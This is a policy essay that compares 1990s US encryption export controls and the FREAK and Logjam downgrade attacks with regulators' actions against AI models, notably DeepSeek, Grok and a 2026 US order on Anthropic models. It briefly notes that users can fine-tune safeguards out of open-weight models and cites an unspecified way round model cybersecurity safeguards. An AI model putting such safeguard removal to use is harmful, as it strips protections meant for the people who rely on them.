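In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email and files. Copies soon reached other countries. US customs officials investigated whether he had exported munitions without a licence, and prosecutors dropped the case in early 1996 without charging him. The three-year investigation put heavy pressure on Zimmermann but removed no copies from circulation. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) cites an Argentine government website that linked to PGP downloads in May 1999.

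The rules also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook but refused him a licence to export a disk containing the source code printed in it. (Source code is the human-readable text from which a computer builds a program.) PGP's supporters took advantage of this difference. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 a later version went to Europe as printed books, which volunteers scanned, corrected and turned back into working software. The scanning was tedious, but once one group had done it, everyone else could copy the software.

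The government also tried to influence what people bought. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. Its 80-bit keys were 2⁴⁰ times harder to guess than export-grade ones, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could get around this arrangement. The chip attached a field that let investigators identify the right key, but only a 16-bit checksum guarded that field, so a user trying random fake values would need about 65,536 attempts on average to find one that passed. Few people bought Clipper phones. The standard was voluntary and buyers had alternatives without a government key, so Clipper's failure is weak evidence about what a ban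 would have done.

Export licences gave the administration a stronger way to pursue the same goal. When it moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department in late 1996, it let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they submitted plans to develop "key recovery", a way for someone other than the user to retrieve a key. This resembled a market-access rule, except that the US government was offering access to other countries' markets. The policy also had a commercial cost. A presidential advisory subcommittee found, in a 1998 report reproduced by Hoffman and colleagues, that foreign governments and security firms were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door.

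Two academics challenged the controls as restrictions on speech. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, but the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and never issued a new one. According to a Lawfare analysis, the withdrawn opinion has no legal force, although other courts have cited it widely.

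Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged US export controls on encryption software that he wanted to use in a course on computer law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the controls, because the government had just rewritten them.

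Besides the lawsuits, the government faced complaints from software companies about lost sales, and in 1996 a committee of the National Research Council advised it to relax the controls progressively without abolishing them. It largely did so in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining controls: a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licensing powers over sales to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. The government had stopped trying to keep strong encryption from ordinary foreign users, but it retained some control over identifiable sellers and sensitive buyers. According to the privacy group EPIC, the American change also weakened supporters of strict controls in other countries.

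### Counting foreign products

By 1999 the number of foreign encryption products had become a political issue. At a U.S. Senate hearing, the sponsor of a bill called the PROTECT Act explained that it would let American companies export strong encryption whenever foreign products were equally strong. A committee approved the bill, but it went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

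Hoffman and colleagues counted foreign encryption products that year, with partial funding from Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that opposed the controls. They searched the web, read trade publications and asked for examples on mailing lists. They found 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey had listed in December 1997. Finding those 149 took three weeks. At least 167 of the 805 products, or about a fifth, used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

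Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, when governments were again discussing mandatory back doors. They found 865 products, including 546 foreign ones, of which 44% were free and 34% were open source. Some products could easily move to another country. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, an open-source disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, at least three successors based in France, Germany and Tanzania continued from its code. Withdrawal by the original developer is the outcome that Article 93 of the AI Act can most reliably bring about, and in TrueCrypt's case it did not end the product.

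Both surveys show that a determined buyer could find strong encryption outside the United States. Schneier and colleagues describe the 1999 survey as showing that the controls did nothing to reduce availability around the world, but neither survey can show this, because nobody can count the products that would have existed without the controls. The controls may even have caused some of the growth, since foreign firms advertised that American law did not restrict them.

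The number of products is also a poor measure of access. The foreign total fell from 805 to 546 between the two surveys, even though the United States had relaxed its rules and the internet had made software much easier to obtain. Schneier and colleagues attribute the decline to the internet, since people no longer needed a local supplier. Their list counts a free Algerian code library for hobbyists' circuit boards the same as a program with millions of users. They acknowledge that the most widely used products were American, and they expected a back-door law to affect mainly people who were not worried enough about surveillance to switch.

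### The companies that obeyed

Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or office software, and in the 1990s the companies that supplied it were largely American. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. Lotus compromised in the international edition of Notes, its email and office software, by using 64-bit keys but encrypting 24 of the bits so that the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to guess only 40 bits, while anyone without its key had to guess all 64. Microsoft warned Windows 2000 customers in *Cryptography Export Restrictions* that their security systems would be weaker in some of the places where they had offices.

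The controls did not stop determined individuals from getting the stronger browser. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Attack of the week* (2015) that foreigners could easily get around Netscape's check of their internet addresses, or use foreign open-source libraries instead. He adds that RSA Security, a large American company, ended up hiring developers abroad because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it. Hoffman and colleagues also found that American firms bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad. American companies therefore complied partly by moving some of the work to places where the controls did not apply.

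Businesses with a great deal to lose could buy software that strengthened the encryption. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold software that added 128-bit encryption to weak American browsers during banking sessions. By 1998, according to the presidential subcommittee, it had half of the European internet banking market. Its success shows that the controls failed to keep strong encryption from European banks. But Brokat had a market mainly because most of the banks' customers were using the weak browsers.

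Surveys of web servers support the view that the controls affected ordinary users. In January 2000, more than 40% of sites outside the United States offered only weak encryption, according to *Most sites ready for SSL progress* by Netcraft, a British company that surveys the internet. Netcraft had earlier found that about one in three sites run by non-US companies could use 128-bit encryption. InternetNews' *Netcraft Survey Analyzes Use of Encrypted Transactions* took this as a sign that the controls had barely inconvenienced foreign businesses. But it also means that about two in three sites could not use 128-bit encryption, although American law did not stop any of these companies from buying a foreign product. Netcraft noted that local cryptography laws accounted for some of the differences between countries.

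Export law was only one cause of weak security. Eric Murray, a security consultant, surveyed servers in July 2000 and rated 38% of them insecure, but he included sites with expired certificates, which result from neglect. Comparing countries helps separate the causes. Netcraft's *Crypto regulations cast long shadow*, from about 2002, reports the share of secure sites whose public keys were short enough to be vulnerable. The table adds each country's legal position in the 1990s.

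| Country | Sites with short keys | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 13.5% | Exempt from most US licence requirements |
| United States | 15.1% | No limit on domestic use |
| United Kingdom | 26.5% | Subject to US export limits |
| Spain | 31.9% | Subject to US export limits |
| France | 41.1% | Subject to US export limits, with its own restrictions on use |

Canada is the most informative case because it was a foreign country that could import strong American products freely, and its sites were about as secure as American ones. With only five countries, differences in wealth or technical skill could explain part of the pattern, but the pattern fits Netcraft's conclusion that US controls had slowed the use of strong encryption abroad. The French case also suggests that restrictions on use can affect businesses, regardless of what individuals do with a copied program.

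### Weakened versions that outlasted the law

Parts of the export versions remained in software for another fifteen years. In the early 1990s Netscape had invented SSL, the protocol that secures connections between browsers and websites. American servers had to connect to browsers with strong encryption at home and weak encryption abroad, so SSL's designers had the browser list the encryption methods it supported and the server pick one. Some of those methods were "export-grade", with 40-bit keys for the data or 512-bit public keys for setting up the connection. Public keys have to be longer because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every possible key.

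Servers kept supporting the negotiation after the United States relaxed its rules, because their operators wanted to stay compatible with old browsers. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that exploited the negotiation. An attacker could intercept a browser's request for a normal connection and change it to a request for an export-grade one. The server would reply with a 512-bit key, and because of a bug, many browsers accepted this unrequested key. The attacker could then factor the key and read or alter the traffic. Green reports that factoring took about 7.5 hours and $104 of rented computing, and since many servers kept the same export key until they restarted, one broken key could expose many connections.

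Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet for servers that still accepted these keys. On 3 March 2015, 36.7% of all servers with certificates that browsers trust did so, or roughly five million machines, including the NSA's website. A week later the share had fallen to 6.5%, and Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, gives 1.8% for March 2016.

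That first fall was fast because a handful of intermediaries could change the settings on huge numbers of machines and remove an unwanted feature within days. Green notes that most of the affected servers seemed to belong to content distribution networks such as Akamai, which deliver web pages on behalf of other sites. Thousands of separate operators took much longer, and among the million most popular domains the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5% in the same week.

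A second attack, Logjam, targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange, another method by which two computers agree on a secret key. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, found in March 2015 that 8.4% of secure sites among the million most popular domains accepted an export-grade version of it. Most of those sites used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations on that number, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. Apache's programmers had added the prime to their web server in 2005, five years after the liberalisation, so they were still building in support for a restriction that no longer applied.

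These scans counted servers that accepted weak keys, not people whose traffic had been read. Up-to-date browsers no longer requested export-grade connections, and both attacks required someone positioned between browser and server. The scans are still strong evidence that the controls had changed what companies built. They also show that copying, which had spread PGP beyond the reach of American law, kept the weakened methods in millions of servers long after the law stopped requiring them.

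### How far the comparison with AI goes

Export controls govern what leaves a country, while market-access rules govern what can be sold in it. Netscape obeyed US export controls because American prosecutors could reach its offices, its staff and all its revenue. The EU has no such power over a laboratory in Hangzhou. Netscape's conduct is therefore better evidence of what a government can demand of its own developers, as Beijing could if it restricted the export of Chinese weights. Current US proposals on Chinese models concern what Americans may bring in. For Europe, the closer precedents are Brokat, a foreign supplier that American law did not bind, and the French websites whose operators were subject to French law.

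The encryption restrictions also had a different aim from many AI rules. The United States wanted foreigners to have weaker encryption, which gave every foreign customer a reason to look for another supplier. Many AI rules require things that at least some customers want, such as documentation or protection against misuse, so a hospital may prefer the compliant model. But customers who want a model without safeguards have as much reason to look elsewhere as foreign buyers of encryption did.

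Strong encryption also ran on any computer, while the largest models need hardware that few users own. It was easy to recreate, too. Bernstein could explain Snuffle in a short paper, and a programmer could write a working version from it. Nobody can rebuild a large model's weights from a description of how it works without paying for much of the training again. Because only a few organisations can make a frontier model, a government has far more control over one before release than it ever had over a cipher, but it loses most of that advantage once the weights are public.

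A cipher has a fixed purpose, and officials can judge its strength from the length of its key. A copy of PGP from 1995 still does exactly what it did then. A model's abilities are harder to measure and can change after release, since users can fine-tune away its safeguards or train it for new tasks. Regulators who approve an open-weight model therefore assess only the version that users start from. Brokat similarly modified Netscape's browser to strengthen its encryption, but it had to supply the strong encryption itself, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model mostly draws on abilities the developer has already built in.

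Finally, encrypted communication requires both parties to support the same method. Weak encryption stayed in use in large part because a server that dropped it risked losing visitors with old browsers. A person running a model on a laptop doesn't need to stay compatible with anyone and can replace the model as soon as a better one appears. Safeguards in an open-weight model are therefore likely to fall out of use much faster than export-grade encryption did, unless hosts and software makers keep them in place.

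### Published material and the 2025 rule on weights

American export law generally leaves published information and software uncontrolled. Encryption was the main exception in the 1990s, which is why Karn could export his textbook but not his disk. The rules of January 2000 brought encryption much closer to the general principle by letting developers put their source code on the internet without prior approval if they notified the government.

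The same principle returned in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 13 January 2025. The framework created the first US export control on model weights, classified as 4E091, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the control excluded any model whose weights were freely available to the public.

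According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule also did not control closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, so its threshold could rise. If a laboratory anywhere in the world published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an American company could then export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence, although it would have needed one the day before. The PROTECT Act had rested on the same reasoning, that there is little point in withholding what foreigners can already get elsewhere. The rule therefore let any developer of open weights, including a Chinese one, loosen American controls on American companies.

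Gomes quotes the bureau's reason for the exemption, that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" suggests a policy judgement that a later administration could revise. Gomes also presents the First Amendment as a real constraint and writes that courts have consistently treated code as protected speech, but the case law is less settled than that. *Bernstein* left no binding appeals ruling, and *Junger* concerned source code that people write and read. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would fill tens of millions of printed pages with numbers that no programmer could follow. The Lawfare analysis argues that weights are generally not protected speech. In February 2026 a federal appeals court set out a test for when computer code is protected speech and ruled against a publisher of files for 3D-printed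 guns.

Nobody had to comply with the 2025 rule on weights because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to take effect, that it would rescind the framework, and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The rule therefore can't show whether such a control would work. Contributors to Just Security argue that export controls on open models would be porous. The history of PGP makes this plausible, at least for models small enough to run without a data centre.

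The United States first applied an export control to AI models on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The department cited a possible way round their cybersecurity safeguards. According to a later Lawfare article, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that the worldwide outage lasted 18 days. Netscape had also struggled to identify foreign users when it offered downloads, and it settled for a check that they could evade. Anthropic could comply completely because it hosted the models on machines it controlled.

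The day after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence and advertised access without borders. Lawfare calls this the market's reply, although a laboratory can hardly prepare such a release overnight. R Street, which campaigns for lighter regulation, argues that the outage helped Chinese developers of open-weight models. That is plausible for customers who had just lost a service they depended on. Unlike Anthropic, Z.ai could promise them that once they had downloaded its model, they would still have it whatever Washington or Beijing ordered next.

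## National actions against DeepSeek and other foreign chatbots

Developers that publish weights often also run a chatbot, which regulators can order them to change. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model under the MIT licence and offered the model free through an app and a website. Within weeks, data protection authorities in about a dozen countries were asking questions. They relied on privacy law because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would not apply until August.

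The GDPR covers a company with no European office if it offers services to people in the EU. National authorities can demand information from such a company, and Article 58(2)(f) lets them limit or ban its processing of personal data. "Processing" means almost anything a company does with the data, including storing it.

### Italy and ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had already used this power against chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American operator of the chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and at the end of March it gave OpenAI a similar order over ChatGPT. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later*, the Garante objected that OpenAI told users too little about what it did with their data, had no valid legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced inaccurate statements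 about people. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it would do in response.

OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy and began negotiating. It rewrote its privacy notices, let users keep their conversations out of training, added an age check, and restored the service by the end of April. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million for the earlier practices, and OpenAI appealed.

The order worked because every Italian conversation passed through computers that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI also wanted its Italian customers back and already had a representative in Europe for the Garante to write to. Even so, OpenAI changed only the service around the model. The Garante had questioned whether the training itself was legal, but OpenAI returned to Italy without retraining or withdrawing the model.

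### The Italian order against DeepSeek

The Garante wrote to DeepSeek's companies in Hangzhou and Beijing on 28 January 2025. It asked what personal data they collected and why, whether they stored it in China, and whether they had trained the model on data scraped from the web. The companies had 20 days to reply and did so in one day. According to the Garante's subsequent order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to. They also said that they had removed the app from Italian stores and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

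On 30 January, officials found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and registered users could log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek offered its service to people in Italy and was therefore subject to the GDPR. It found that the company had a privacy policy only in English, gave no clear legal basis for each use of data, stored the data in China without the required safeguards and had no EU representative. The same day, it ordered both companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

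This amounts to a ban on the chatbot, which can't answer a question without processing it. But the Garante addressed its order only to the two companies and did not tell internet providers to block the site, so it depended on DeepSeek to turn Italians away, as OpenAI had done. Ignoring the order is a criminal offence in Italy and can also bring GDPR fines, but neither is much of a threat to a company with no premises outside China.

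DeepSeek apparently continued to serve users in Italy. In a decision on a separate case, Italy's competition authority describes how its officials tested the chatbot on 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the ban (AGCM, 2025). They asked it in Italian how it was, and it replied. DeepSeek also told the authority that its chat page had been accessible from Italy since November 2023, which is hard to reconcile with its January claim that it had never entered the Italian market. A lawyer might argue that the two statements are consistent because a website anyone can visit does not target Italy in particular.

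DeepSeek added terms for Europe to its privacy policy in a version dated 14 February 2025. In the December 2025 version, it gives legal bases for each purpose for which it processes data and states that it stores data in China. It still offers Europeans no clear way to keep their prompts out of training. *DeepSeek One Year Later* reports that the Italian ban was still in force in January 2026.

### South Korea

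DeepSeek entered the South Korean market on 15 January 2025, with no local representative and a privacy policy only in Chinese and English. On 31 January, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) emailed the company questions under the Personal Information Protection Act. DeepSeek did not dispute the law. According to the regulator, Fortune (2025) reported, the company admitted that it had given too little thought to Korean privacy rules. The PIPC expected the fixes to take a long time and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app in the meantime. DeepSeek agreed, and the app was removed from Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February.

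South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek's app stopped only new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use DeepSeek on a personal computer, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). The article cites an estimate that about 1.2 million Korean smartphone users used DeepSeek in the last full week of January, second only to ChatGPT.

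The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. According to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or asking their permission. One recipient, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, had received the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it did this to improve security and the interface, but the PIPC considered sending the prompts unnecessary.

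By then the company had made most of the changes. It had named a local representative by the end of February, and on 17 March it began letting users exclude their prompts from training. It published a Korean privacy policy on 28 March and stopped sending new prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April. DeepSeek also added an age check at registration and fixed security weaknesses that the inspectors had found.

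The PIPC issued its remaining demands as recommendations, including that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already transferred. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), such recommendations become binding if the company accepts them within ten days. They then count as a correction order, and the company must report on how it carried them out. DeepSeek put the app back in Korean stores on 28 April, just over ten weeks after withdrawing it.

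*DeepSeek One Year Later* treats this as full acceptance, whereas The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes it as partial. A Korean official told the newspaper that DeepSeek could decide when to resume downloads once it had complied, so the app's return does not prove that the PIPC had verified every change.

The PIPC planned follow-up inspections at least twice a year. *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of regulatory actions, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. But the event on that date was a competition for good administrative practice, so the entry is weak evidence that the monitoring has ended.

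### A Greek order and a German request

Because DeepSeek had no European establishment, no single EU authority took the lead, and each national regulator could act separately. Most went no further than inquiries or public warnings. The Greek authority focused on a breach that DeepSeek could hardly dispute, its failure to name a representative in the Union. Article 27 of the GDPR requires this of foreign companies that serve Europeans. Luxembourg's regulator had warned in February that the lack of a representative made it "difficult, if not impossible" for people to exercise their rights.

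On 21 May 2025 the Greek authority issued an interim order telling DeepSeek to appoint a representative. On 28 May the company reported that it had hired Prighter, a Vienna firm that represents foreign companies, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day. Hiring such a firm costs little and requires no change to the chatbot or the model.

DeepSeek avoided a fine in this case, but in July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American operator of the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000. According to the news agency Radiocor, the breaches included appointing an EU representative late, weak age checks and inadequate privacy information.

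On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for moving data outside the EU. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June Kamp sent notices to Apple and Google under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone report illegal content to a platform, which then has to decide what to do about it. She said DeepSeek had not given her office "convincing evidence" that German users' data was as well protected in China as in the EU.

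9to5Mac's *Germany asks Apple and Google to pull DeepSeek AI app* quoted Google as saying it was reviewing the request. Neither company removed the app, and Germans could still download it in January 2026. The companies could reject the requests because they were notices, not orders.

They also had a legal argument for doing so. Kamp relied on the GDPR's rules for "transfers" to other countries, but Christakis, a co-author of *DeepSeek One Year Later*, points out that the EU's data protection board does not count it as a transfer when a foreign company collects data directly from European users. DeepSeek would still owe those users security and transparency under other GDPR articles, as the Garante had found. Kamp's case was stronger where DeepSeek passed data on to other Chinese companies, but a store's lawyers could reasonably hesitate to call an app illegal on a contested reading of the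 law.

### Italy's competition authority gets commitments

AGCM took up a different problem in April 2025, suspecting that DeepSeek was breaking Italian consumer law by not warning users clearly enough about "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact. DeepSeek told users only that answers were "for reference only", and did so in English even when they wrote in Italian.

DeepSeek did not answer the first letter, so AGCM published the notice in its official bulletin in June. The company first asked to see the file on 27 August, nearly five months after the case began. It cooperated from then on, and its Milan lawyers attended a hearing on 16 September and filed commitments, which they improved twice. AGCM made the commitments binding on 16 December without finding an infringement. If DeepSeek breaches them, AGCM can fine it €10,000 to €10 million, and for repeated breaches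 it can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days.

AGCM's *DeepSeek/Informativa su "allucinazioni"* (2025), the published text of the commitments, commits DeepSeek to a permanent warning in Italian under the chat box and another below answers on medical, legal or financial subjects. DeepSeek would also show an Italian translation of its terms of use to visitors with Italian IP addresses. A few months earlier, it had claimed not to be in the Italian market. A company that can recognise Italian visitors well enough to show them Italian terms can also refuse to serve them, so technical difficulty probably did not keep DeepSeek from obeying the Garante's order.

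DeepSeek's last commitment was to reduce the model's hallucinations by filtering its training data, training on specially written questions and answers, and penalising false answers during later training. This is the only measure in any of these cases that could alter the weights DeepSeek publishes. AGCM valued it highly, but the text sets no target for reducing the error rate and describes several of the steps as already taken. A developer that wanted a better model would probably have taken all of these steps anyway.

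According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), DeepSeek's warnings about hallucinations were in place by 30 April 2026. The French developer Mistral and a Turkish chatbot service had settled similar cases. Italy had thus obtained a properly labelled Italian version of DeepSeek's service, even though its privacy authority had told the company to stop providing it.

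A third Italian regulator, the communications authority AGCom, sought a role in the case, arguing that DeepSeek worked like a search engine and so fell under the DSA, which AGCom enforces in Italy. AGCM had sent its greeting to the chatbot partly to answer this argument. Google responded to the same words with results for a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied conversationally.

### Why DeepSeek cooperated in Seoul and resisted in Rome

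The most common explanation is that DeepSeek had more to fear from the Korean regulator, the PIPC, than from Italy's Garante. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes how the PIPC fined the online retailer AliExpress 1.97 billion won (about €1.3 million) in 2024 and ordered the deletion of an AI model because Kakao Pay customers' data had been illegally transferred to China. *DeepSeek One Year Later* gives the deletion order particular weight. But the Garante had fined OpenAI more than ten times the amount of the AliExpress fine only a month before it wrote to DeepSeek. Neither regulator had an obvious way to collect a fine from DeepSeek in Hangzhou, and an order to delete R1 could not have affected the copies other people had already downloaded.

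*DeepSeek One Year Later* also mentions a Korean rule, tightened in April 2025, that requires foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries to use them as representatives. The rule can't explain much, because DeepSeek had named its Korean representative two months before the change and told AGCM that it had no offices outside China.

South Korea may have mattered more to the company. In March 2025 the PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-soo, told reporters that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important, according to The Asia Business Daily. DeepSeek had reason to, since it had more than a million users there within weeks of launch. But the chatbot was free in both countries, so its users brought in little immediate revenue, and nobody has published DeepSeek's expected earnings in either.

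A staff shortage could explain some of the delays. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, and it faced inquiries from a dozen authorities at once. OpenAI was much larger and had Microsoft's backing when the Garante acted against it. But overwork is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's reply to the Garante, which came 19 days early and disputed the law instead of asking for more time.

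The order of events suggests that DeepSeek learned from its experience in Italy. On 29 January it denied that the GDPR applied to it, and Italy banned it the next day. DeepSeek received South Korea's questions on 31 January and never made the same argument there. It also cooperated later in Greece and with Italy's competition authority (AGCM), which would be odd if it had given up on the European market.

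Learning does not explain why DeepSeek refused Berlin's demands in May, and the main reason was probably how hard they were to meet. Elsewhere, DeepSeek had agreed to appoint representatives, translate documents, add warnings and stop sending prompts to one supplier. Kamp wanted it to leave the German app stores, stop sending data to China or prove that Chinese law protected Germans adequately. DeepSeek, whose premises are all in China, would have needed a separate European operation to meet the second demand, and it could hardly meet the third, since it does not control Chinese law. The PIPC was more flexible. It asked for a legal basis, clear disclosure and the deletion of certain prompts, and its head of investigations acknowledged that ChatGPT also sends Korean data abroad.

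The Garante's order was harder still to satisfy, because it required DeepSeek to stop and listed no steps that would end the ban. The difficulty of each demand explains DeepSeek's responses better than the reputation of each regulator does, though a few cases involving one company can't settle the matter. Greece, for instance, is a smaller market than Italy or Germany, but DeepSeek met its demand for a representative within a week, although that representative serves the whole EU.

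Most of DeepSeek's concessions also applied only in the country where it made them, so there was little sign of a Brussels effect. DeepSeek gave Koreans an opt-out from training that Europeans still lacked at the end of 2025, and it gave Italians terms in their own language.

### What happened to the published weights

None of these authorities ordered DeepSeek to withdraw its weights or a model hub to stop distributing them. The table shows what each action changed.

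| Action | App | Website | Users' data | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, privacy order | DeepSeek withdrew it from Italian stores a day earlier | Still answered in December 2025 | DeepSeek rewrote its policy but apparently kept processing | No change |
| South Korea | No new downloads for ten weeks | Stayed open | Opt-out from training, no more prompts to Volcano Engine | No change |
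| Greece | No change | No change | A representative for complaints | No change |
| Berlin | Stayed in the stores | No change | No known change | No change |
| Italy, consumer case | Warnings in Italian | Warnings and terms in Italian | No change | Possible effect on later models |

The regulators were enforcing privacy law, and their immediate concern was what DeepSeek did with people's conversations. If a company in Milan runs R1 on its own server, its employees' prompts stay there and DeepSeek receives no data. The Garante's order does not apply, and the company is responsible under the GDPR for any personal data it enters. In this respect a downloaded copy is easier to regulate than the app, because the company handling the data is in Italy.

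Luxembourg's regulator came closest to addressing the model files. On 3 February 2025 it advised organisations not to install DeepSeek's model in their computer systems or type personal data into the DeepSeek website. This advice was not legally binding. Some governments went further for their own employees' devices.

At the end of January 2025 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that because DeepSeek's model was open source, India could host it on domestic servers after security checks. Indian developers and users could then use the model without sending their data to China. India would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to do the same with ChatGPT, whereas DeepSeek's licence already allowed anyone to host the published weights. Vaishnaw's statement is not evidence that the government went on to host the model.

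Hosting a model domestically separates it from its foreign operator, so a rule about where data goes can achieve its purpose without DeepSeek's help. Indian courts would also have authority over the local host. Korea's regulator, the PIPC, took a similar view. While it was still investigating DeepSeek's app, Ko said the use of open-source models should be encouraged, though he wanted agencies to watch for security problems.

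Moving the model to Indian servers doesn't fix problems in the weights. *DeepSeek One Year Later* cites a US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. A copy hosted in India would start with the same tendencies. The host could try to train them out, but would need to test the result. 9to5Mac describes such retraining as relatively easy with the local models and impossible for users of DeepSeek's own app.

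Not everyone in India accepted the minister's distinction. In February 2025, two lawyers asked the Delhi High Court to ban DeepSeek altogether as a threat to privacy and national security. In October the court asked the government how it would address the risks, and the government had not yet answered when *DeepSeek One Year Later* appeared in January 2026. A ban on the app would be simple enough to define, but a ban on "DeepSeek" would also have to specify whether Indian companies could run the published weights.

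### The blocks on Grok

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, a hosted chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people had used it to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia's communications regulator followed the next day, and the Philippines shortly afterwards. Indonesia and Malaysia relied on rules against unlawful online content. The Malaysian regulator had already sent notices to xAI and its social network X, and found their answer inadequate because it relied mainly on users to report abuse.

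Within days X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, the Philippines lifted its block that month, and Indonesia restored access conditionally on 1 February. xAI was also under pressure from investigations by regulators in Britain, the EU and California, so X's decision can't be attributed to the blocks alone.

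People in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur could get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. But Grok's image generator ran on computers that xAI controlled, so any restriction the company added applied to those users too. xAI had published the weights of some older Grok language models but not of the image generator. If it had published those, people who downloaded the generator could have kept making the same images, whatever xAI changed in its own service.

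## What usage and download figures show after the bans

Italians turned to virtual private networks (VPNs) in April 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in their country after the Garante's order. The block was sudden and affected only Italy, so economists could estimate its effects by comparing Italians with their neighbours.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses data on more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares their public activity from Monday to Thursday in the week before Italy's ban with the same days in the week after. It then subtracts the change among developers in the other three countries from the change among Italians. This method, called difference-in-differences, measures the effect of the ban if Italians would otherwise have followed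 the same trend as the others. The two groups' trends were not diverging before the ban, and repeating the analysis with a false ban date one week earlier showed no similar pattern.

The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, with the sample average in brackets.

| On a given day | All developers | Newer accounts (2017 or later) | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did any productive work on GitHub | +0.6 (23.1%) | +1.9 (23.4%) | −0.8 (22.9%) |
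| Share of proposed code changes that project owners accepted | +0.5 (3.6%) | +1.2 (2.6%) | −0.3 (4.7%) |
| Closed an issue, such as a reported bug | −0.5 (1.4%) | −0.2 (0.9%) | −0.8 (2.0%) |

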